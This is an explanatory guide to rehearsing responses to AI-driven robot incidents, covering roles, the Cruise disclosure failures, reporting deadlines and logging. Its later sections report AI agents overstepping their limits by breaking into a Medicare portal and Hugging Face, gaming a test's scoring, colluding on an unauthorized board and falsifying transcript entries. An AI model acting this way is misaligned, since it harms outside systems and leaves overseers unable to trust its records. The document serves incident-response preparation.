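The 1.5 seconds in the calculation applies only if someone is close to the button and knows what it does. A person standing six metres away needs almost four seconds just to walk there. People nearby may also not know how to stop the robot. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts the death of the maintenance worker Kenji Urada in Japan in 1981. His colleagues didn't know that opening the safety fence would cut the robot's power, so they couldn't help him until someone managed to turn the robot off.

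A safe rescue drill uses a weighted dummy in place of the technician. Staff isolate the arm, support it with a hoist, and practise releasing the brakes and unbolting the shelf. They should test the stop buttons separately, with nobody in reach of any arm. An evaluator can time the rescue and the stop test, and count the people and locks at each gate. For a more accurate count, the warehouse could tell staff that it is reviewing its safety procedures and then watch an hour of ordinary security video. At Ajin, such a review would have shown people entering without locks before anyone died.

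If the warehouse bought a humanoid, it would need a different drill. Staff would have to know whether each button makes the robot stand, kneel or fall, and where they can safely be while it does so. Engineers often test humanoids hanging from a frame, which prevents falls but creates another hazard. In 2025, the owner of a Unitree H1 humanoid posted a video of it thrashing about. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports his later explanation that his team had run software for controlling the whole body while the robot's feet were off the ground. Before a drill with a suspended robot, the warehouse should ask the maker which control mode is safe to use.

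## Who takes part, and what does each role have to decide?

Both warehouse scenarios depend on people knowing which decisions are theirs. An exercise shows this best when each player has at least one decision that nobody else can make for them. Nine roles cover most robot incidents:

| Role | Decision | Information needed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Whose request comes first? | One shared list of confirmed facts | Starts fixing the fault and stops leading |
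| Floor supervisor | Stop one arm or all twelve? | Who is near the arms, and which arms each button stops | Waits for permission |
| Robot safety engineer | Is it safe to approach or restart an arm? | Locks, stored energy and the reason for the stop | Gives in to a delivery deadline |
| Machine learning engineer | Keep the model, restore an older version or switch it off? | Version history and saved camera images | Changes the model before saving the evidence |
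| Security analyst | Treat this as a possible attack? | Login records, visitor list and photographs of the scene | Looks only for a network intruder |
| Supplier contact | Which data can the supplier release, and when? | The contract, and reports from other customers | Promises data without the authority to release it |
| Lawyer | Which authorities must the company tell? | Injuries, and the time the company learned of them | Approves a report without asking the engineers what is new |
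| Communications lead | What can the company say now? | Confirmed facts, and when someone last checked them | Repeats a statement that is no longer true |
| Executive | How long can the company afford to keep the arms stopped? | Cost per day and the conditions for a restart | Announces a cause to calm a customer |

In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles. Each role needs a deputy, and the facilitator can check that there is one by announcing, for example, that the lawyer is on a ten-hour flight and can't be reached.

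### Roles in the published frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security guidance, lists fewer roles. Its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) divides five tasks among an incident commander, an AI engineer, a legal and compliance role, and a communications role. When a model is taken offline, for example, the engineer does the work, the commander is accountable for it, legal and compliance staff give advice, and communications staff only need to be told.

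This arrangement suits a chatbot better than a robot. If an arm has pinned someone against a shelf, the nearest person has to stop the arm without waiting for a commander. CoSAI also puts the AI engineer in charge of the technical investigation. In the arm 8 scenario, she could study the model for days and find nothing, because a colleague's reset had started the arm moving.

CoSAI's recommended response team adds data scientists, security analysts and business staff, but nobody whose job is to isolate a machine. This is understandable because the plan covers language models and AI agents, and CoSAI tells readers to adapt the list. A warehouse should add the floor supervisor and the robot safety engineer. CoSAI also recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, which would take 72 person-hours a year with nine players and two-hour sessions, not counting preparation.

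Brennen's guidance for In-Q-Tel names no job titles. Instead, it lists nine topics that an AI incident response policy should address:

1. Who takes part in the response
2. Who makes decisions during an incident
3. How to judge an incident's urgency
4. How to reproduce and verify an incident
5. When to watch a system and when to stop it
6. How to keep the chain of custody for affected systems and data
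7. How to communicate during and after an incident
8. Who is accountable for the response
9. Who revises the policy over time

Brennen lists the decision-maker and the accountable person separately, which is useful in robot incidents. A floor supervisor may decide to stop all twelve robot arms, but a senior manager should answer for the lost orders, or supervisors will hesitate to stop the arms. Before an exercise, planners can also check the company's policy against Brennen's list and write injects that test any gaps they find.

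Lawyers differ in emphasis on how much of an existing cyber plan to reuse. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, advises against a separate playbook for AI incidents and recommends keeping the same leadership team and the same way of choosing a crisis commander. Mayer Brown warns that relying too heavily on cyber response capabilities "may backfire in some incidents". A warehouse can follow both by keeping one chain of command but not always putting someone from the security team in charge. If the arm has injured someone, a manager who knows the warehouse floor may be a better lead.

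### Clearing the scene or preserving it

Suppose the technician is free, but broken boxes block the ambulance crew's way out. Arm 9 has stopped with a 9-kilogram box hanging over the aisle. The safety engineer wants to clear the broken boxes and lower the hanging one. The security analyst has noticed an unfamiliar picture on the shelf and doesn't want anyone to touch anything.

The facilitator can give each of them a card with a reason the other doesn't know, then give the incident lead one minute to decide. A good lead deals with people first, then anything that could still hurt someone, then evidence. Someone who isn't helping with the rescue can film the aisle while the others work. The picture can stay where it is, because it isn't in anyone's way.

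CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. That is reasonable for a compromised server, but on a warehouse floor it should apply only to machines that have already stopped and can't hurt anyone.

Outsiders may also control the scene. After the San Francisco collision described below, the police let the robotaxi company take its car back to its premises in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. The company couldn't begin downloading the full data until it had the car back. An exercise could include an inspector who seals off arm 8 while its logs are still inside.

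### Getting data from the supplier

In the warehouse, the machine learning engineer needs logs of the model's inputs and the movements it output. Some of those logs are on the supplier's servers. The supplier's support desk replies that its lawyers must approve the release, which will take three days.

CoSAI assigns responsibility for detecting incidents to the companies that use AI, and responsibility for the underlying model and the computers that run it to their suppliers. A company may therefore have to investigate an incident without the data that would explain it. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* gives the example of an attacker who tricks a customer service chatbot into revealing personal information from a connected database. It says the response to such an incident often stalls.

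Hengesbaugh recommends writing incident response into supplier contracts, and CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) gives examples of evidence a customer could require from a vendor. The lawyer should bring the real contract to the exercise and find the clause that entitles the warehouse to the logs. If there is no such clause, the after-action report should record that gap.

The supplier might then offer its own conclusions instead of the data. The players should treat these conclusions as one piece of evidence and keep asking for the logs. Meanwhile, the executive has to decide how long the arms can stay stopped without an answer.

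Inviting the supplier's real account manager would make the replies more accurate, but it might stop the warehouse's staff from speaking freely about who was to blame. A company could have its own staff play the supplier in the first session and invite the account manager to the next.

### Announcing a cause too early

An hour into the incident, a large customer threatens to leave. The executive wants to tell the customer that the supplier's faulty update caused the accident and that the problem is over. The claim sounds plausible because the update arrived last night.

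The communications lead should offer a statement that will still be true tomorrow. It could say that a robot arm injured a worker at 9:10, that all twelve arms have stopped, that the company doesn't yet know the cause of the injury, and that the next update will come at 15:00. Someone also has to be responsible for the statement after its release and withdraw any sentence that turns out to be wrong. The facilitator can test this by announcing half an hour later that one of the "confirmed" facts is false.

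### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company handled the aftermath, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They could reconstruct much of the next morning from internal messages:

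- At 2:14, the full 45-second video became available, but the system alerted nobody. A link reached the staff at 6:28.
- At 3:45, an engineering director reported in a chat channel with 77 employees that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath.
- At 6:00, more than 100 people attended a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging. The chief operating officer messaged six senior leaders about it, including the chief executive.
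- At 6:45, senior leaders discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided not to.

Cruise staff preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wrote in their notes that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". But they planned to play the video and wait for questions, and nobody from Cruise raised the dragging in any of that day's briefings.

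| Authority | Contact on 3 October | How it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30. The video failed before the dragging. | Cruise sent the full video at 13:40. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Meeting at 11:30. The DMV says the video ended at the first stop, but most Cruise staff recall playing all of it. | Another government agency mentioned it. |
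| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30. Cruise didn't mention the dragging. | Cruise sent a written account and the full video on 19 October, but only the video showed the dragging. |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Video call at 15:30. The video played properly. | They saw the car move, asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it. |

Several roles failed at once at Cruise. More than 200 employees passed through the virtual "war room", but the company's investigators concluded that "there was no captain of the ship". The company's playbook assigned an incident commander, but one interviewee said staff had abandoned the playbook as "too manually intensive".

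Cruise left the written reports to NHTSA largely to a paralegal while the employee who had set up the reporting system was on holiday. The paralegal didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first report at 14:37, almost 11 hours after the director's message. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning only her medical condition, and the paralegal reported no updates. After Cruise's majority owner, General Motors, urged the company to include the dragging, the 30-day report was the first to say that the taxi had pulled her forward.

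The communications team was dealing with early news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole accident, and Cruise's leaders wanted people to know about the Nissan. Shortly after midnight, before the team knew of the dragging, it drafted a line saying that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Staff kept giving reporters that line into the afternoon of 3 October, by which time senior members of the team knew it was false. The line stayed in the talking points until 13 October.

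At midday on 3 October, engineers had also asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify doing so.

### What followed for Cruise

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It objected to the car's behaviour and to the company's failure to disclose it, so a frank briefing might not have prevented the suspension. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Eleven employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

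NHTSA later announced a consent order over several incomplete crash reports. The penalty was $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). In November 2024, Cruise also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

Cruise's investigators found that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead regulators. But *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that the company accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

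Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The time-stamped messages are therefore better evidence than the firm's conclusion about motives. They show that the fact was available before every briefing, regardless of what people intended to do with it.

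A warehouse can rehearse this failure cheaply. At minute 10, the facilitator tells only the machine learning engineer that arm 8 moved again after its first stop. At the end, the evaluators check whether that fact appears in the lawyer's draft report, the press statement and the executive's notes. Posting it in a crowded chat channel shouldn't count as telling everyone, because Cruise did that and the failure still happened.

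### The Medicare portal breach

A warning can also get lost between organizations. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

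- 19 June: The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another agency and then broke into the Medicare portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
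- 11 September: Staff found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

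*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The news reached his office 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took 83 of those days to send the email, including at least 29 after its security team had recorded the breach. The government took the other nine days, and better handling of the inbox could have shortened that delay.

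For a warehouse, the equivalent would be a supplier that finds a dangerous fault in version 4.2 and emails a maintenance manager who left in March. In a tabletop exercise, staff can agree who should receive such a warning and when the supplier should phone. A small functional exercise would better test whether the warning reaches the right person. The supplier sends a message marked as a drill to the address in its records, and someone times how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the robot arms.

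### Reporting deadlines

Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so somebody needs to write down that time. These are the main deadlines, from shortest to longest:

| Deadline | Rule | Whom it binds | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | US workplace accident rules | Employers | A worker's death |
| 24 hours | US workplace accident rules | Employers | A worker's admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye |
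| 24 hours | California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 days | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement |
| 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI models | A critical safety incident |
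| 10 days | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A death |
| 15 days | California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Other critical safety incidents |
| 15 days | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Other serious incidents |

Only the first two rows apply to an ordinary American warehouse. If the technician is admitted to hospital for treatment, her employer has 24 hours from learning of it to tell OSHA. If she dies that night, the employer has eight hours from learning of her death. These deadlines apply whether the cause was an AI model, a worn brake or a reset button. Some states run their own workplace safety agencies and may set stricter deadlines.

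SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not bind the warehouse, even if its robots use a frontier model, because both laws are aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful models. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the RAISE Act's reporting duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither would apply to a typical robot supplier.

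Article 73 is more relevant to robots, but it mainly binds the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A European warehouse that only uses the system would have to inform the provider promptly. The provider must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In the exercise about falling boxes, this requirement could complicate the supplier's offer to restore version 4.1 within five minutes.

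Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main rules for these, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Reports are unlikely to be due before then. The lawyer should check before each exercise whether the dates have changed and whether the robot counts as high-risk.

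The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns governments against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. The forum represents AI developers, which would have to meet those deadlines, but the concern is reasonable because finding a cause can take weeks. A company can avoid the problem by including only what it knows in its first report and marking the cause as unknown. Cruise didn't have to guess to meet its one-day deadline, because its engineers had worked out the most important fact before dawn.

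## Which logs does an exercise test?

Cruise's engineers could work out what had happened because the car had recorded the collision. A warehouse may have no such recording. Its robot arms produce a lot of data, but some of it disappears within seconds and some sits on the supplier's servers. Staff can use an exercise to find out which records they could retrieve.

### Records and the questions they answer

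Investigators need several records to reconstruct a robot incident, because each answers a different question:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Camera frames | What images did the model receive? |
| Instruction | What task did the robot have? |
| Model version | Which model was running, and when did it last change? |
| Proposed action | What movement did the model output? |
| Executed action | How did the arm actually move? |
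| Joint forces | Did the arm hit something, or did something push it? |
| Safety controller state | Was a stop active, and when did someone reset it? |
| Remote commands | Did a command arrive over the network? |
| Access logs | Who logged in, and when? |

Some systems crop or shrink each image before the model receives it, so an engineer who replays the original image may get a different movement. If the model adds randomness to its output, the log also needs the seed, a starting number that lets the engineer repeat the same random choices. The record of the executed action should come from sensors in the joints, because if the controller copies its own command into the log, the record will match the command even when the arm swings the wrong way.

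### Comparing proposed and executed actions

Suppose arms 3 and 6 both swing right into the aisle at 10:42. To a bystander, the two swings look the same. The log has an entry every tenth of a second:

| Time | Arm | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07.1 | 3 | 2 cm left | 2 cm left |
| 10:42:07.2 | 3 | 9 cm right | 9 cm right |
| 10:42:07.1 | 6 | 2 cm left | 2 cm left |
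| 10:42:07.2 | 6 | 2 cm left | 9 cm right |

Arm 3 did what the model proposed, so the controller worked and the error came from the model or its input. An adversarial patch would leave the same logs as a faulty model, so the engineers should look at the camera frames next. Arm 6 did something the model had not proposed, so restoring an older model would not help. The controller or a motor may have failed, a remote command may have overridden the model, or something may have pushed the arm. Logs of remote commands and joint forces can help the engineers tell which happened.

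Some difference between the two columns is normal. A real arm lags slightly behind its commands, and during a protective stop it should stay still whatever the model proposes. The warehouse should therefore measure the difference on an ordinary day. Some models output several movements at once, so the log has to show which image each movement came from.

Comparing the move the model proposed with the move the arm made would not explain the accident with arm 8, because both were to the shelf. The safety controller's record would show the reset that caused the accident.

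### Synchronizing the clocks

For arm 8, investigators need to know whether the reset came before the movement. Suppose a colleague pressed the reset button at 9:10:00 and the arm moved two seconds later. If the control panel's clock is five seconds fast, its log records the reset at 9:10:05, after the movement, and the reset appears unrelated to the accident. A clock that gains just two seconds a day is a minute fast after a month.

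The usual remedy is to set every device's clock from the same time server. Staff can check that the clocks agree by pressing arm 7's emergency stop in view of a security camera, then comparing the time of the press in the video, the arm's log and the panel's log. Investigators of an incident that day would need to correct the recorded times by any differences.

The timestamps on proposed and executed actions need to agree much more closely. If arm 3's executed actions were timestamped a tenth of a second too early, its 9-centimetre swing would line up with a proposal to move 2 centimetres left, and a model error would look like a controller fault.

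### Overwriting, restarts and chain of custody

Many recorders continually overwrite their oldest data. If a 30-second buffer keeps running after a collision, the evidence is gone half a minute later, while people are still calling an ambulance. The system should therefore save the buffer automatically after any stop. It should also save the images after each failed grip, because arm 5 dropped six hoses in ten minutes without triggering a stop.

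A technician who restarts a robot to try to fix a fault can destroy evidence of what caused it. The robot's computer loses whatever is in working memory when the power goes off. During start-up, it may clear fault codes, overwrite an old log file or install a waiting update. The arm may also return to its home position, and then nobody can measure where it stopped.

Rescuers still have to isolate an arm before they reach in, without waiting for its logs to download. A recorder with its own battery and permanent storage preserves the logs when the arm loses power. The warehouse should ask its supplier whether isolating an arm also switches off the arm's computer.

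Once an engineer has copied a log, the chain-of-custody record should state who made the copy, when, from which machine and where the copy is now. She should also calculate a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and store it separately. If someone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly change. A matching hash months later is good evidence that the copy is unchanged, but not that the original log was accurate.

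### How much storage the cameras need

Most of the data comes from the cameras. Suppose each arm has two colour cameras that take ten images a second, each 640 by 480 pixels, and the recorder stores them uncompressed with three bytes per pixel:

- One image: 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 bytes
- Both cameras for one second: 921,600 × 2 × 10 = 18.4 MB
- One hour: 18.432 MB × 3,600 = about 66 GB
- A 30-second buffer: 18.432 MB × 30 = about 553 MB

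Twelve arms would produce almost 800 GB an hour, which is too much to keep for long, but their 30-second buffers would need only 6.6 GB in total. Ten minutes of images from arm 5 would take 11 GB.

The other records are tiny compared with the images. If an arm has six joints and the recorder stores a four-byte position and a four-byte force for each, 100 times a second, it produces 4,800 bytes a second. Ninety days of this would take about 37 GB, the same space as 34 minutes of uncompressed images. A warehouse therefore has little reason to delete its joint data after a week just because the images take up so much space.

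Ordinary video formats save space by discarding fine detail, and a model's output can depend on that detail. An engineer who replays a compressed image may therefore fail to reproduce the fault or produce a new one. The patch attacks in Wang and colleagues' simulations mostly survived compression, so a compressed video might still reproduce a patch's effect, but it may not reproduce subtler faults. Lossless compression keeps every pixel but saves less space.

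A good compromise is to keep compressed video of the whole shift for people to watch, plus the exact model inputs from around each stop or failed grip. If the model uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, those inputs take up about a sixth as much space as the original images, or roughly 90 MB for 30 seconds.

### Event recorders

An event recorder stores a robot's inputs, decisions and movements for later investigation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka with proposing one called the "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The paper argues that a record of the robot's internal states just before an accident would let investigators discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is optimistic for a vision-language-action model, because its internal states are long lists of numbers that investigators can't read directly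 as reasons. A record of the model's inputs and proposed actions is more useful.

In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argues that the law should require such a recorder in every robot. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for robots that interact with people. According to Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2*, data flows only from the robot's controller to the recorder. This design is sensible for a warehouse too, because a faulty recorder cannot send the arm a command.

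Cars already have recording rules. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to record when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. This record can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but it contains no images of the road. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule for event data recorders in American cars. It lengthens the pre-crash record from five seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two to ten times a second.

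### What the mock investigations found

The RoboTIPS project developed the ethical black box and tested it by staging accidents with volunteers. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot. RoboTIPS reports that two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, examined the robot's logs and correctly deduced the robot's role.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe another exercise in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged in a mock warehouse in February 2024. A volunteer playing "Paul" lifted boxes in an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms. In the story, Paul scuffles with his co-worker Mike, who falls and says Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him. Paul denies it. Later, working alone, Paul drops a box on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, while a manager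 thinks he was too upset to control it.

The volunteers improvised their lines, and only Paul knew the whole plot in advance. The two investigators arrived after the accident knowing only the type of robot. They interviewed everyone and then examined the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 values logged once a second.

When Paul fell, all the recorded values had dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, and they were right, because the organizers had disconnected it as planned. The record supported Paul's account over the manager's theory. In a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, the RoboTIPS team had written that the advantage of such a recorder is having a "built-in witness".

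The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from saving the readings from Paul's muscle sensors. The sampling may also have been too slow to catch a shove, which can take less than a second. A robot arm could likewise swing into someone and back between two samples.

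The investigators recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail. A warehouse could similarly set its recorders to send an alert when data stops arriving, so that staff learn of the gap before an accident.

These exercises show that investigators can use a recorder to resolve a dispute between witnesses, but not how much it improves investigations in general, because no second team investigated the same accident without the data. A warehouse could test this by giving one group only the witness statements and another group the logs as well.

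### What EU law requires companies to keep

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require machines, including new industrial robots, to identify the software they need to run safely and collect evidence of changes to their software or settings. The AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk AI systems. The main one, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

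| Record | Minimum retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a machine and the versions of its safety software | Five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Safety-related decisions by software in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year | 20 January 2027 |
| Event logs of stand-alone high-risk AI systems | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Event logs of high-risk AI in regulated products | Six months | 2 August 2028 |

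The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery, which includes most robots, out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging and on how long providers keep logs, but the rules listed don't include Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs for six months. A European warehouse therefore shouldn't assume that this duty will cover its robot arms.

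The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". A model that detects people and stops a robot arm would probably count, because its purpose is to prevent injury. A model that only moves boxes might not, since automation alone is not a safety function under the regulation.

Even where these rules apply, they may not help a warehouse investigate an accident. The five-year and one-year records exist solely so manufacturers can prove compliance when a national authority asks. A warehouse that wants to see them should write access into its contract. Article 12 also doesn't specifically require robot logs to include camera frames or proposed actions, so a supplier might comply without storing either. A draft European standard may make the duties more concrete. Its uses include designing logging and evidence collection, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

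### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had far more records than a warehouse would have. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorized message board that the agents shared.

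| Question | What they established | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Some 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model. | Whether a few agents ran on other models |
| When did it happen? | The sequence of main events | The exact time of most actions |
| Why did they do it? | They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances |
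| Were the records complete? | They covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. | What the missing parts contained |
| Were they genuine? | Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all in small and obvious trials. | Whether any better falsification escaped notice |

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To judge whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. A warehouse could similarly pick ten dropped boxes from its maintenance records and check whether each appears in the robot logs.

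On 6 July, while responding to an earlier problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of a server, which erased an older message board that held some evidence. After the attack, the company deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. Both steps may have been reasonable containment, but they limited what anyone could learn afterwards. A warehouse that returns to version 4.1 of its model should make sure the supplier keeps a working copy of version 4.2.

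The investigators also depended on OpenAI's choice of files. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit they received 1,196, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. The larger set led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If a robot supplier sends a warehouse "the relevant logs", the players should ask how it decided which ones were relevant.

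Three people could not read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

The reconstruction took weeks. Hugging Face made its first disclosure on 16 July, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a detailed timeline followed on 27 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published their findings on 26 August, more than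 six weeks after the attack began.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's own report, published the same day, as the fuller account of what happened before and after the attack. The independent report mostly covers 7 to 13 July. Readers commenting on its web version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized this narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact non-public information. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not assess OpenAI's response.

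OpenAI's report also describes warning signs from the weeks before the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others. An exercise should therefore also check who reads the logs when nothing seems wrong.

### Asking for a record in an exercise

A request for "the robot's logs" is too vague to test anything, because almost any file would satisfy it. The facilitator should proceed like this:

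1. Start with a question, such as "Did the model tell arm 8 to move?"
2. Ask for a named record that should answer it, such as arm 8's proposed actions from 9:09 to 9:11 yesterday.
3. Time how long it takes until someone can open the file.
4. Give the file to a person who did not retrieve it and ask them to answer the question.

As in the exercise about falling boxes, the staff have a day to retrieve real examples. The results might look like this:

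| Question | Record | Time to retrieve | Did it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model was running? | Version history | 4 minutes | Yes, version 4.2 |
| Who reset arms 7 to 9? | Safety controller log | 12 minutes | No. It shows which panel, but everyone uses the same login. |
| Did the model propose the movement? | Proposed actions | 22 hours, from the supplier | Partly. The log has only one entry a second. |
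| What did the camera show? | Camera frames | Not available | No. The buffer had overwritten them. |

The team delivered three of the four logs within a day, or 75%, but only one record had all the information needed to answer its question. The evaluators should report both figures. Each failure also suggests a specific fix, such as personal logins at the panel or a buffer that saves automatically after a stop.

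For a harder test, an engineer can stage a harmless event the day before the exercise. With nobody in reach of the arms, she presses arm 7's emergency stop at 14:03, resets it, and sends the arm a remote command to move its empty gripper ten centimetres. Only she and the facilitator know what she did. The players have to work out from the records what happened, in what order, and who did it.

She can also unplug one of the recorder's sensors on a test arm and record how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody notices within a week, the recorder needs an alarm.

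## Does rehearsal improve the response to real incidents?

Companies rehearse because they expect to handle a real incident better afterwards. Researchers have more often measured something easier, such as how prepared people feel when the session ends. It helps to separate four outcomes:

- **Participants feel readier.** After the exercise about arm 8, the shift supervisor says she would know what to do.
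- **The organization fixes its plan.** The warehouse adds sensors that cover the blind spot behind each arm.
- **The team does better in a later exercise.** Six months on, staff stop all twelve arms in two minutes instead of nine.
- **Real incidents go better.** An arm pins someone, and colleagues free them sooner than they would have without the rehearsal.

Each outcome can occur without the others. For example, the supervisor can feel readier while the blind spot remains, and an engineer can remove the blind spot without anyone's skills improving. The fourth outcome matters most but is the hardest to measure, because serious incidents are rare and nobody can replay one with an unrehearsed team.

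### Feeling readier

The first outcome has the most evidence. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers. Right after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Only a few studies measured later effects, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted or improved a real response.

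Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* that researchers have also paid little systematic attention to whether full-scale exercises build knowledge and skills.

### Fixing the plan

The most common organizational benefit in the 2017 review was finding gaps in plans and procedures, which helps only if someone then closes them. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* makes the same point about national exercises, and two well-known cases show what can happen when gaps are reported but not fixed.

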